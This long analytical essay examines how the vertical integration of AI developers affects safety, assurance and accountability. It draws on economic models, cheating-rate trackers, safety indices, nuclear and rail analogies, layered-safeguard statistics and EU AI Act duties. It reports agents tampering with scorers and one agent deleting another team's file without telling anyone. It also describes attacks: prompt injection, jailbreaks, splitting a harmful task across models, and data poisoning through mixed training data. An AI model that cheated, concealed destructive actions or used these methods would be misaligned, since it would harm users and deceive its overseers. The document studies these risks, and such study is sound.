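Neither paper models an integrated firm, so its behaviour has to be inferred. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, a single owner would keep all the revenue and pay all the costs, so it would choose the levels that maximise combined profit. Those are 0.5 for the general technology and 1 for the finished product, the same levels the two rules achieved. A weak minimum would have no effect, because the owner has no other firm to leave the work to.

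In Tsoy's model, the case closest to a single owner is one in which all the firms coordinate to maximise their joint profit. A single owner would not have to bargain for its share of the benefit, which is a reason to do more at the developer's end. But it would also own all the competing deployers, so none of them would improve safety to take customers from another. With the three deployers described earlier, their target would fall by more than a fifth. This loss comes from eliminating rivals within a layer, so a developer that bought only one of the deployers would not cause it.

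Buying one deployer may be enough to solve the original problem. Suppose the developer in the first example owned one of its three customers. It would save 4 in its own product and recover a third of the 8 that the other two saved, for a total of 6.67. That is more than the fix costs (6), so the developer would make it, and the two independent deployers would also benefit. OpenAI is roughly in this position. It runs ChatGPT, and Qian and colleagues report that Harvey and Thomson Reuters build legal assistants on its models.

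Independent deployers benefit only if the fix is in the model they share. An integrated developer could put it in its own application instead, and may prefer to if that wins customers from rivals. Economides warns that when there is competition, an integrated firm with market power may degrade quality for its rivals or make its parts incompatible with theirs.

Integration can also tie a product to one model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, find that merging a developer with a deployer removes the fee between them, so the deployer puts more effort into adapting the model. In their illustration, the deployer earns 5 per unit of use and pays a fee of up to 2.5. Removing the maximum fee doubles both what the deployer keeps and its initial effort.

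But the merged firm uses only its own model, even if a rival's would be easier to adapt. Consumers can be worse off when experience with one model does little to make later work on it cheaper. Xu and colleagues study adaptation in general, but the same could happen with safety, since a merged firm that uses only its own model can't switch to a safer one as an independent deployer can. The loss is smaller if the merged firm can use a rival's model for some of its work, as Microsoft could by using the Anthropic models it already offers on its cloud.

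## Do integrated firms have better safety records?

In theory, a firm that owns the whole stack has more reason to fix a flaw in its model, because it keeps all of the benefit. If that were the main influence on safety, integrated developers should have the best records. Published measures don't show this, but they are too few and too crude to rule out a smaller effect.

### How often agents cheat

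On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. It includes a measure of how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, cheat on ordinary work. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model attempts 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, told to free up space in storage that several teams shared, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

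| Developer | Place in the stack | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models and applications; rents most of its compute | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Anthropic | Models and applications; rents most of its compute | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5), 14.1% (Opus 5) |
| Google | Chips, cloud, models and applications | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 18.6% (Gemini 4 Hydrogen), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
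| xAI | Data centres, models and applications, within SpaceX | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The two firms that rent most of their compute did better than the two that own theirs. But the rates for Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ more than those for GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7, even though Google had the same chips, data centres and applications for both models. Anthropic's rate fell by more than two-thirds between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 without a comparable change in what it owned. Much of the difference in rates must therefore come from something that varies between models within a firm.

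Training is the most likely explanation. Britain's AISI, which ran its own tests for cheating, attributes the behaviour largely to how developers train a model, and not only to how capable it is (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). Its results also rank the leading firms differently. In 475 runs of its hacking tests per model, three OpenAI models cheated 11.4% to 14.1% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 9.1% of the time (The Next Web, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). These were older models on different tasks, and with 475 runs a rate near 10% is uncertain by almost three percentage points either way.

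Gray Swan's figures are even less precise. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the tests can't reliably distinguish Anthropic's newest models from OpenAI's or from Gemini 4 Neon, though they can distinguish all of these from Grok 4.7.

Safety rankings also depend on the hazard, so an integrated firm can lead on one measure and trail on another. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page or file for an agent to read and obey. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting these, while attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Single jailbreak attempts seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

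### Grades for safety practices

Tests of finished models miss most of what a company does to prevent harm. The Future of Life Institute tries to grade those practices. For the July 2026 edition of its index, staff used company documents, press reports, outside benchmarks and a survey to collect evidence on nine developers, with a cutoff of 3 June. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), then averaged them within each domain and across domains.

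| Developer | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The institute doesn't sort the companies by structure, but a rough sorting is possible. Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud and xAI belong to groups that combine models with very large data centres of their own. They ranked third, fourth, sixth and seventh of nine, an average of fifth, and their average score was 1.21, against 1.32 for the other five. OpenAI is hard to place because it has begun to design chips. Counting it as integrated reverses the result, with the integrated firms averaging 1.43 and the others 1.09. Because the result depends on how one company is classified, it is no basis for a claim about ownership.

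Other ways of dividing the nine give much larger gaps. The five American companies average 1.78 and the other four 0.64. The five that answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) also have the five highest scores. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, and the answers gave reviewers more evidence that could earn credit, so the index partly measures willingness to disclose. Another indicator is whether developers stop fine-tuning from disabling safeguards, which a company that publishes its weights can hardly do.

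*The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, declined to speculate when asked whether the top three do well because they are American or because they are the richest companies and have worked on safety the longest. Krishan notes that the four highest-scoring companies are all American and have closed models, but xAI, also American and closed, scored close to DeepSeek.

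The index is weakest on the protection of model weights, where integration would probably matter most. The institute couldn't assess spending on this because companies rarely disclose it. Reviewers could see who has the formal power to stop a release, and the structures look much alike across companies. They found it unclear whether any body inside Google DeepMind could halt deployment without the agreement of senior executives. At OpenAI, leaders can override the internal safety advisory group. Alibaba divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. An integrated firm should find this kind of coordination easy, but Alibaba still received a D-.

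### Too few companies

With only nine companies, a pattern would have to be very clear to mean much. If structure had no effect, four integrated firms would still take the top four places by chance once in 126 tries, because there are 126 ways to choose four companies out of nine. Less clear patterns are more likely to arise by chance. The three leaders rank in order from the most modular, Anthropic, to the most integrated, Google, but three companies would fall into that order by chance one time in six.

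A larger sample of companies wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because structure is correlated with wealth, age, country and openness. Better evidence would come from a company that changed its structure while similar companies kept theirs. The closest example is xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026. xAI fell from a D to an F between the institute's winter 2025 and July 2026 indexes, but so did DeepSeek, which wasn't acquired. xAI also stopped answering the survey, which could have lowered its grade regardless of its safety work. And it owned its supercomputer before the acquisition, so it was already partly integrated.

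### Nuclear plants after their sale

The US electricity industry provides a much better comparison. Until the late 1990s, a typical utility generated power and delivered it to customers at prices set by a regulator. When states opened their markets, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers, which had to sell their power at wholesale market prices. The median sale was in 2001. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) describes the utilities that kept the remaining plants as vertically integrated.

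Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this using difference-in-differences, which compares the change at plants that were sold with the change over the same years at plants that weren't. Suppose yearly incidents fell from 10 to 6 at the sold plants and from 10 to 8 at the others. The method treats the fall of 2 at the unsold plants as the national trend and attributes only the extra 2 to the sale. This is right only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales, so Hausman also adjusted for differences in the plants' technology and size.

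In a summary of the work, Hausman (2014) reports that safety improved at the plants that changed hands, with fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator, lower radiation exposure for workers, and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare, so the safest reading is that the sales did not make safety worse and may have made it better. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that the sales also raised generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which could have been expected to produce more accidents.

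Economists Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai raised several problems with the safety result in a replication, and Hausman (2019) responded to these in *Comment*, published in the same journal.

The plants left integrated companies and lost their regulated prices at the same time. Hausman's explanation depends on the change in prices. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so in a competitive market every day of an unplanned shutdown costs its owner a large profit. A utility whose regulator let it recover its costs lost less from a shutdown. On this account, an integrated utility that sold its power at market prices might have improved just as much, and separation by itself may have done little.

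AI developers have a weaker version of this incentive. A developer loses revenue immediately if its model goes offline, but most safety flaws don't take a model offline. Unlike a reactor, which may have to stop when it has a fault, a chatbot can keep earning money while giving dangerous advice. Hausman stresses that the incentive depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant. The Future of Life Institute recounts the nearest AI equivalent, in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended within days of its release. Commerce used export-control powers, citing national security, and it has nothing like the nuclear regulator's routine inspections and maintenance rules.

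The sale of a reactor also left safety work within one organisation, which both ran and maintained the plant. Only the sale of its electricity moved to a market. When separate firms make an AI model and the product built on it, the safety work is divided between them. The nuclear result therefore supports the claim that a specialist facing market prices can be as careful as an integrated firm, but it gives no evidence on how well two firms coordinate.

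Hausman could not measure the risk of a catastrophe and had to assume that plants with fewer small incidents were also less likely to have a large one. Tests of AI agents rely on the same assumption. It has some experimental support in AI. Faisal reports that Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Another caveat is that owners of plants close to shutting down might skip repairs because they expect no future profits. A developer running out of money could skip precautions for the same reason.

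### Garages, aircraft and railways

Emissions testing separates the effect of competition from that of ownership better than nuclear power does. In many places private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits, and drivers choose the garage. In 2013 Victor Bennett and colleagues published an analysis of 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. The number of rivals varied from place to place, but ownership did not change. Cars and drivers also vary by place, so competition may not explain the whole difference in pass rates, but the risk of losing customers is a plausible reason for garages with more rivals to pass more cars.

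The lesson applies more to the companies that test AI models than to developers. A developer that picks and pays its own auditor is in the same position as the driver. Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. The outside auditors promised in the White House accord could face similar pressure if developers can replace a strict one. More auditors could make this worse unless someone other than the developer chooses among them.

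Boeing's case is closer to a modular AI product, because the work itself passed between companies. In 2005 Boeing sold its factory in Wichita, Kansas, which became Spirit AeroSystems and continued to build fuselages for the 737. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Spirit had delivered the fuselage with faulty rivets near the panel, and Boeing's workers had opened the panel so that Spirit's could repair them. Nobody recorded this, and the panel was reinstalled without the four bolts meant to hold it. US investigators blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. Boeing completed its purchase of Spirit's Boeing work in December 2025.

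The supplier's defect made the repair necessary, but the decisive omission in the paperwork happened in Boeing's own factory. Airbus also bought large parts from Spirit, so outsourcing to that supplier can't be the whole explanation. Boeing had changed in other ways since 2005, including losing experienced workers during the pandemic, and it bought the Spirit factory back too recently to show whether safety has improved. For AI, the case mainly illustrates how a change made to fix one firm's fault can introduce another fault when no one records the change. Similarly, a deployer that fine-tunes a model to correct its answers may weaken its safeguards without noticing.

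Britain broke up its state railway on a larger scale in the mid-1990s, giving the track to a company called Railtrack and the trains to about 25 operators. Railtrack hired contractors to maintain the track. In October 2000 a rail broke under a train at Hatfield and four people died. Both Railtrack and its contractor had known the rail was cracked, but neither had made sure it was replaced. Railtrack's successor, Network Rail, took maintenance back in-house within a few years.

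The overall accident record doesn't show the harm from separation that Hatfield suggests. Andrew Evans, a statistician of transport safety, compared accidents after privatisation with the trend before it and found no evidence that safety had worsened. Most measures were better than the earlier trend predicted. This doesn't prove that separation helped, because traffic was growing and the railway was fitting new equipment to stop trains that passed red signals.

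Investigators of an AI accident can trace a missed handover between two firms, and their report will make the boundary between the firms look dangerous. They don't report on accidents that a second firm's checks prevented, so a collection of incident reports can show how separation fails but not whether it fails more often than integration.

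## Can a system built from separately supplied parts be shown to be safe?

Before a product is released, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough. The evidence and argument behind that decision are called assurance. When several firms supply the parts, the seller may have test results for each part but much less evidence about the whole, and good results for the parts don't establish that the whole is safe. The seller can still make a reasonable case for safety, but only for one combination of parts in a stated use, and it may have to make the case again when a supplier changes something.

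Engineers like modules because they reduce the testing needed. Suppose a company wants to offer a product with any of three models, four safety filters and five sets of model instructions. If the parts don't affect one another, the company can test each part once, which takes 12 rounds of testing. If every combination can behave differently, it needs 60. Other firms can also reuse a module's test results. A brake maker tests its brake up to a certain load and temperature, and a carmaker that stays within those limits doesn't have to repeat those tests.

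This works only if the brake's specification covers everything about it that matters to the rest of the car.

### Why AI parts are different

The specification for an AI model mostly covers how to send a request, how long the text can be and what form the reply takes. It doesn't define which requests the model will refuse or how often it will make things up. A supplier can therefore swap in a new model that takes requests in the same format but behaves differently, and the customer's software will keep running without an error message.

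Many AI parts also lose their separate identity when firms combine them. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when connected, with a blended soup. Fine-tuning is like the soup, because the deployer's data changes the same weights that hold the developer's safety training. Nobody can separate the two firms' contributions by inspecting the finished model.

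Parts that stay separate can behave differently depending on what the others pass to them. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine a support chatbot for a company's employees. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside classification service labels the case a mental health crisis, and the model replies accordingly. A moment of stress ends in a formal report, although each part may have worked roughly as its supplier intended. Testing the model alone would miss this, and testing the finished chatbot might reveal too many crisis reports without showing which part to fix. Neumann and Singh argue for audits that trace how parts affect one another, though they haven't tried one.

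Hopkins and colleagues studied a related problem, in which an employer has to explain a hiring decision that rests on a chain of models from several suppliers. Each supplier can explain only its own model, so the employer has to combine their explanations. The researchers prove that the error in the combined explanation can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations with small networks, rejected applicants who followed the combined explanations would also have changed more about themselves than they needed to. A single firm with access to every model could compute the explanation directly.

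### A model and a filter

Suppose a developer reports that its model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests, and another firm reports that its filter misses 5%. If a deployer uses both, a harmful request succeeds only when both fail. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the model fails on 100 and the filter on 50. The number that succeed depends on how much those two groups overlap.

| Overlap between the failures | Requests that succeed, out of 1,000 | Rate |
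|---|---|---|
| They never fail on the same request | 0 | 0% |
| Their failures are independent | 5 | 0.5% |
| Their failures have a correlation of 0.3 | about 25 | 2.5% |
| The model fails on every request the filter misses | 50 | 5% |

Both firms' scores could be accurate, and the deployer still wouldn't know whether its product lets through one harmful request in 20, one in 200 or none. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for any two safeguards that see the same request:

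combined failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. If the failures are independent, ρ = 0 and only p₁p₂ remains. In the last row of the table, ρ is about 0.69, the highest it can be when one part fails twice as often as the other.

The more safeguards a system has, the more it matters whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they always coincide. They also compare seven techniques for making AI systems do what people intend and tentatively conclude, from theory alone, that many could fail under the same conditions.

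Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested seven safeguards on two open-weight models. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to judge, the assembled system let through more attacks than the separate scores predicted. It also refused 83% of harmless test requests, when the formula predicted 60%. One reason for these gaps may be that some safeguards change the text the next one receives, which the formula ignores. Nearly all the protection came from a single classifier, which cut the success rate of one type of attack from 74% to 3% but let through 19% of another type. The models were small and dated from 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to current products.

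A deployer can also credit one part with another part's work. A refusal may come from a filter the deployer bought or from the model's own training. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) kept the filter and the models the same and found that the filter was responsible for 0%, 41–45% or 99% of the refusals credited to it, depending on how they set up the test. If the model is doing all the refusing, a deployer that switches to a cheaper model may lose protection it thought came from the filter.

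Buying safeguards from different firms should reduce the overlap in their failures, but perhaps not by much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models and found that when two of them both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Having the same developer raised agreement by only 2 percentage points on those questions and by 7 on another set. More accurate models agreed more, even across developers. Both studies measured errors of knowledge and judgment, and failures to refuse may overlap less, but a deployer can't assume that two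 suppliers' models fail independently.

### Safe parts, unsafe combinations

Some combinations are dangerous even though each part is harmless alone. Suppose a company buys one agent to look things up and another to send email. The lookup agent comes in two versions, one that can read confidential customer files and one that reads only public documents. The email agent also comes in two versions, one that can write to anybody and one that can write only to staff. Of the four pairs, only the one that reads confidential files and writes to anybody can leak customer files to outsiders.

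*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may together be able to reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. Approving components one at a time therefore does not formally guarantee that the system is safe.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a short proof that a regulator cannot draw up a list of approved agents such that a system is safe exactly when all its agents are on the list. An agent that reads confidential files would have to be on the list, because it is safe when combined with an agent that can email only staff. An agent that can write to anybody would also have to be on it, because it is safe when combined with an agent that reads only public documents. But the agent that reads confidential files and the agent that can write to anybody can leak files together, so no such list exists. The regulator could ban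 one of these two agents, which would also ban a safe product, or it could approve combinations of agents instead of individual ones.

These proofs rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that dangerous combinations are common. In the example, a rule against using the two riskier versions together is enough, as long as somebody knows what both agents can do.

An attacker can also combine models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested on 300 cases whether models would write code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never did, and the weaker open-weight model Llama 2 70B did so at most about 3% of the time. When the researchers divided the work so that Claude received only harmless requests, the two together succeeded 43% of the time. Other pairs gained less, in one case rising from 25% to 31%.

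These models are now old, but the problem doesn't depend on their age. The stronger model's developer sees only innocent requests and would find nothing wrong in testing. Integration doesn't help much, because the criminal chooses the parts, and one of them can be an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

### Training data from several sources

Data can also seem harmless until a developer mixes it with other data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a small model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them still answered in English. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary number lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on the mixture answered in German to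 72% of prompts containing the name and none without it. Training for longer on the original lists alone didn't have this effect, so the change came from adding the ordinary data.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that contrast explains the result. In the original lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so nothing in the data connects German to the name rather than the task. The ordinary lists have the same task without the name, which leaves the name as the feature associated with German.

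They found a similar effect with harmful behaviour. The suspect data consisted of examples in which an assistant cheated its grader after being told to care only about passing. A model trained on these alone gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, against 4.3% for the model without this training. When clean examples made up 80% of the training set, the rate rose to 15.7% under that instruction but stayed at about 4.5% under an ordinary one.

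A buyer who tested the suspect data by itself would therefore find almost nothing, and testing the finished model with ordinary instructions could also miss the problem. The researchers fine-tuned only two small language models, so nobody knows whether the effect appears in frontier models or in models trained from scratch. The effect also depended on the clean data resembling the suspect data, and unrelated clean data often produced little or no effect.

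### Teams of agents

Agents can be less safe as a team even when they all use the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. They were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money.

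With some models, the teams' software caught far fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. A test of one agent doesn't predict how a team of the same agents will behave, and neither does a test of the team on another task.

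Transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest that some work went undone in teams because no agent took responsibility for it. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the assembled software on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix it when they noticed. Across the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on average, and adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. On the news task, this explanation held consistently for only one model.

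Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when their instructions stressed safety, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable fix combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system that could change any file. In a product made by several firms, there may be nobody who can do the lead's job, because no firm can change the others' parts. The comparison with firms is only an analogy, since the study covered only Claude models and its agents all worked towards the same goals.

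Agents that work for different people have further problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with separate agents for each user, in 77 scenarios and with five models. In one setting, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent completed 64% of the most valuable work the budget allowed. Separate agents completed 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. Many agents in large teams never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

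In another setting, agents placed group orders or bookings, and one user had a special request. The agent that placed the order almost always had a message about the request, but it had read the message before ordering in only 47–67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Claude cases on a platform that blocked orders until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these cases succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the block. Letting only a lead agent place the order did no better than a plain rerun, although a lead had helped in the computing task. The right fix therefore depends on the system, and finding it requires testing the agents together.

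A booking site could impose the platform rule on agents from any firm, so the agents don't need to have the same owner. Separate agents can also do better than a single shared agent. At a simulated clinic, Opus 5's separate agents successfully handled 70.5% of patients, and 95.3% with three extra instructions. The single agent handled 84.3% without those instructions. Most of the scenarios test for poor service rather than danger, but the single agent also did better in nine that involved safety, such as one where a person had to eat early because of medication.

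### Assurance methods

A deployer can start by keeping a record of every component, including the versions of the model, filter and instructions, the fine-tuning data, and the date of each change. Software firms call this a bill of materials. When researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging component, in December 2021, many companies first had to find out which of their products contained it. A good record makes that search quick, but it doesn't show how the parts behave together. It may also be incomplete, because developers often keep their training data secret and some agents choose their tools while they work.

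Testing the whole system gives the most direct evidence, but it takes many attempts. To be 95% confident that a product lets through fewer than 0.5% of harmful requests, a tester needs about 600 attempts with no failures. Testing all 60 combinations in the earlier example would take 36,000. The result applies only to requests like the ones in the test, so an attacker who tries something new may do much better. Testers can learn more from each attempt by recording which part blocked it, which Zhang and colleagues point out requires no extra tests.

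A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Their main benefit for assembled systems is that the writer has to state the assumptions. In the example of the model and the filter, suppose the deployer claims that fewer than 1% of harmful requests succeed. If its only evidence is the two suppliers' scores, it has to assume that the correlation between the model's failures and the filter's is below about 0.08. A reviewer can then ask for a test of that assumption.

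*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that calling a component safe means little unless the context of use is specified, and that evidence can refute a safety claim but never prove it absolutely. A safety case can't remove that limit, and it can make a weak argument look thorough, especially when the company selling the product writes it and no outsider has the access to check it.

Monitoring can catch problems that tests missed, but each firm usually sees only its own part of the system. *Pandora's Toolbox* notes that a monitor able to read everything each agent reads could detect a harmful task split among several agents. But the agents may belong to different companies, which have reasons to keep their data from one another.

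Deployers also have to retest after a supplier's update, even when the update is an improvement. Suppose the filter misses 5% of harmful requests, and the developer's new model fails on 8% of harmful requests instead of 10%. If the old model's failures were independent of the filter's, 0.5% of harmful requests succeeded before the update. If the new model's failures include every request the filter misses, 5% succeed after it, ten times as many.

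A deployer can test an update before its customers receive it only if the supplier gives notice and keeps the old version running for a while. Where the law doesn't require this, the deployer needs a contract that does, and that also requires the supplier to share test results and report faults promptly. A small company has little power to demand such terms from a developer with thousands of customers. It could run its own copy of an open-weight model instead, but then it would have to fix flaws itself.

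### What one owner changes

An integrated firm already has every part's records, so it can run one test programme on the assembled product. It can hold back a model update until the products that use it pass their tests, and it can give one person authority over the whole system, as Srinivasan and colleagues did with their safety lead. Hopkins and colleagues expect teams inside one organisation to solve problems between parts more easily, because they don't face the barriers to sharing information that separate companies do.

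Common ownership doesn't make it easier to predict how the parts will behave together. An integrated firm with three models, four filters and five sets of instructions still has 60 combinations to test, and each of its divisions can assume that another is checking the whole system, as the agents on the sepsis task seem to have done.

An integrated stack also loses the check that an outside buyer provides. A deployer that pays for another firm's model has reason to doubt the developer's scores and run its own tests, although it can usually test only from the outside. When the model and the product come from the same firm, the people who check the model work for the company that wants to sell it. They may also use the firm's own models to check it, which adds another bias. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than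 themselves, especially those from the same developer, because the graders and the graded models made the same mistakes. Using another developer's model as the grader would reduce this bias but probably not remove it, because models from different firms also often make the same errors.

An outside tester with the same access as the firm's own staff would have both the information and the independence, and would need permission from only one firm rather than from every supplier. But that firm can refuse unless the law requires it to give access.

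## Who is answerable when an AI system causes harm?

Suppose a hospital's software fails to warn doctors that a patient is developing sepsis, and she loses a leg. She will probably want an explanation, and compensation from whoever made the mistake. If several companies supplied the software, each may have contributed a little to the failure, and none may look clearly at fault. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, in writing about government officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996.

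The firms may also not know about one another. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe an "accountability horizon", the point in a supply chain beyond which a firm no longer knows who is involved or what they are doing. A firm often knows little about anyone beyond its direct contract partners. Suppose the hospital buys a sepsis warning tool that reads notes produced by a transcription firm's model, which the firm adapted from a large developer's model. The patient deals only with the hospital. The hospital may never have heard of the developer, and the developer does not know that its model is used in diagnosing sepsis. Whichever company receives the patient's complaint may not know what went wrong.

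### One patient in three markets

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) works through a case like this one. It sorts the participants in an AI supply chain into six roles: infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries that do jobs such as fine-tuning or monitoring, firms that sell to users, and users. One firm can fill several roles.

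They also distinguish four responses to a harm. Recourse stops the harm. Repair corrects it and tries to return the injured party to where they were before. Reparation compensates them, and prevention keeps the harm from happening. A response has to be achievable, and the parties have to agree to it or be made to accept it.

In their hypothetical case, one company runs the hospital's electronic health records, another makes the model that transcribes doctors' dictation into those records, and a third makes the sepsis model that uses them. The transcription company releases an update that works better overall but gets a few medical terms wrong when they are spoken in certain accents. As a result, the sepsis model underestimates the danger to some patients, and their doctors respond too slowly. Several hospitals then drop the sepsis model. Its maker loses these customers because of an update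 by a company it may not know exists, and the transcription company may never learn that its update caused the problem.

If one integrated firm owns the record system and both models, it can fix the fault without anyone's permission and try out updates on a few hospitals before releasing them to the rest. But the hospital may have to take the products as a bundle, which is slow and expensive to replace. Nobody outside the firm sees how it handles updates unless a regulator demands access. Hopkins and colleagues expect such a firm to fix faults in the order that suits its business and to argue that the hospital misused the product. The software may work better next time, but the patient is unlikely to get an admission of fault or an offer of money.

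The horizontally integrated market is close to horizontal concentration. One company makes both models, while the record company stays independent. The record company can see what the models produce and what happens to patients afterwards, so it might notice that sepsis warnings fell after the update. The patient's lawyers would then have a source of evidence that the model company doesn't control. But the model company has no real rivals, so it has little reason to compensate anyone and can make hospitals take both models or neither.

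In open competition, the hospital contracts with each supplier separately and can easily replace the sepsis model, but a new model that reads the same faulty notes can make the same mistake. Hopkins and colleagues think that competing firms would adopt common standards and offer refunds more readily, and that a lawsuit would be fairly simple if the patient knew who was involved and could show what each party had done. The accountability horizon suggests that these conditions often do not hold.

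This argument is based on a hypothetical case and has no data on what happens to injured patients. It also fails to separate ownership from incompatibility. The integrated firm's bundle is a problem because its parts don't work with anyone else's, but a firm could own every part and still let hospitals swap one out. Open competition lets the hospital switch suppliers, which mostly protects future patients. The woman who lost her leg needs compensation, and whether she gets it depends less on the market than on what the law lets her prove and whom it lets her sue.

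### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes duties on firms but gives an injured person no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make it easier to claim for harm caused by AI, but dropped it in 2025.

The Act's terms differ from the industry's. A "provider" is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A firm that builds another company's model into a product is therefore the provider of that product. A "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system, such as the hospital.

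Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators and give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2026. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from both duties unless the model is one of the most capable, which carry extra duties.

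The heavier requirements fall on providers of high-risk systems, who must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The sepsis tool would very probably be high-risk in one category or the other, but its provider has at least another year before the requirements apply.

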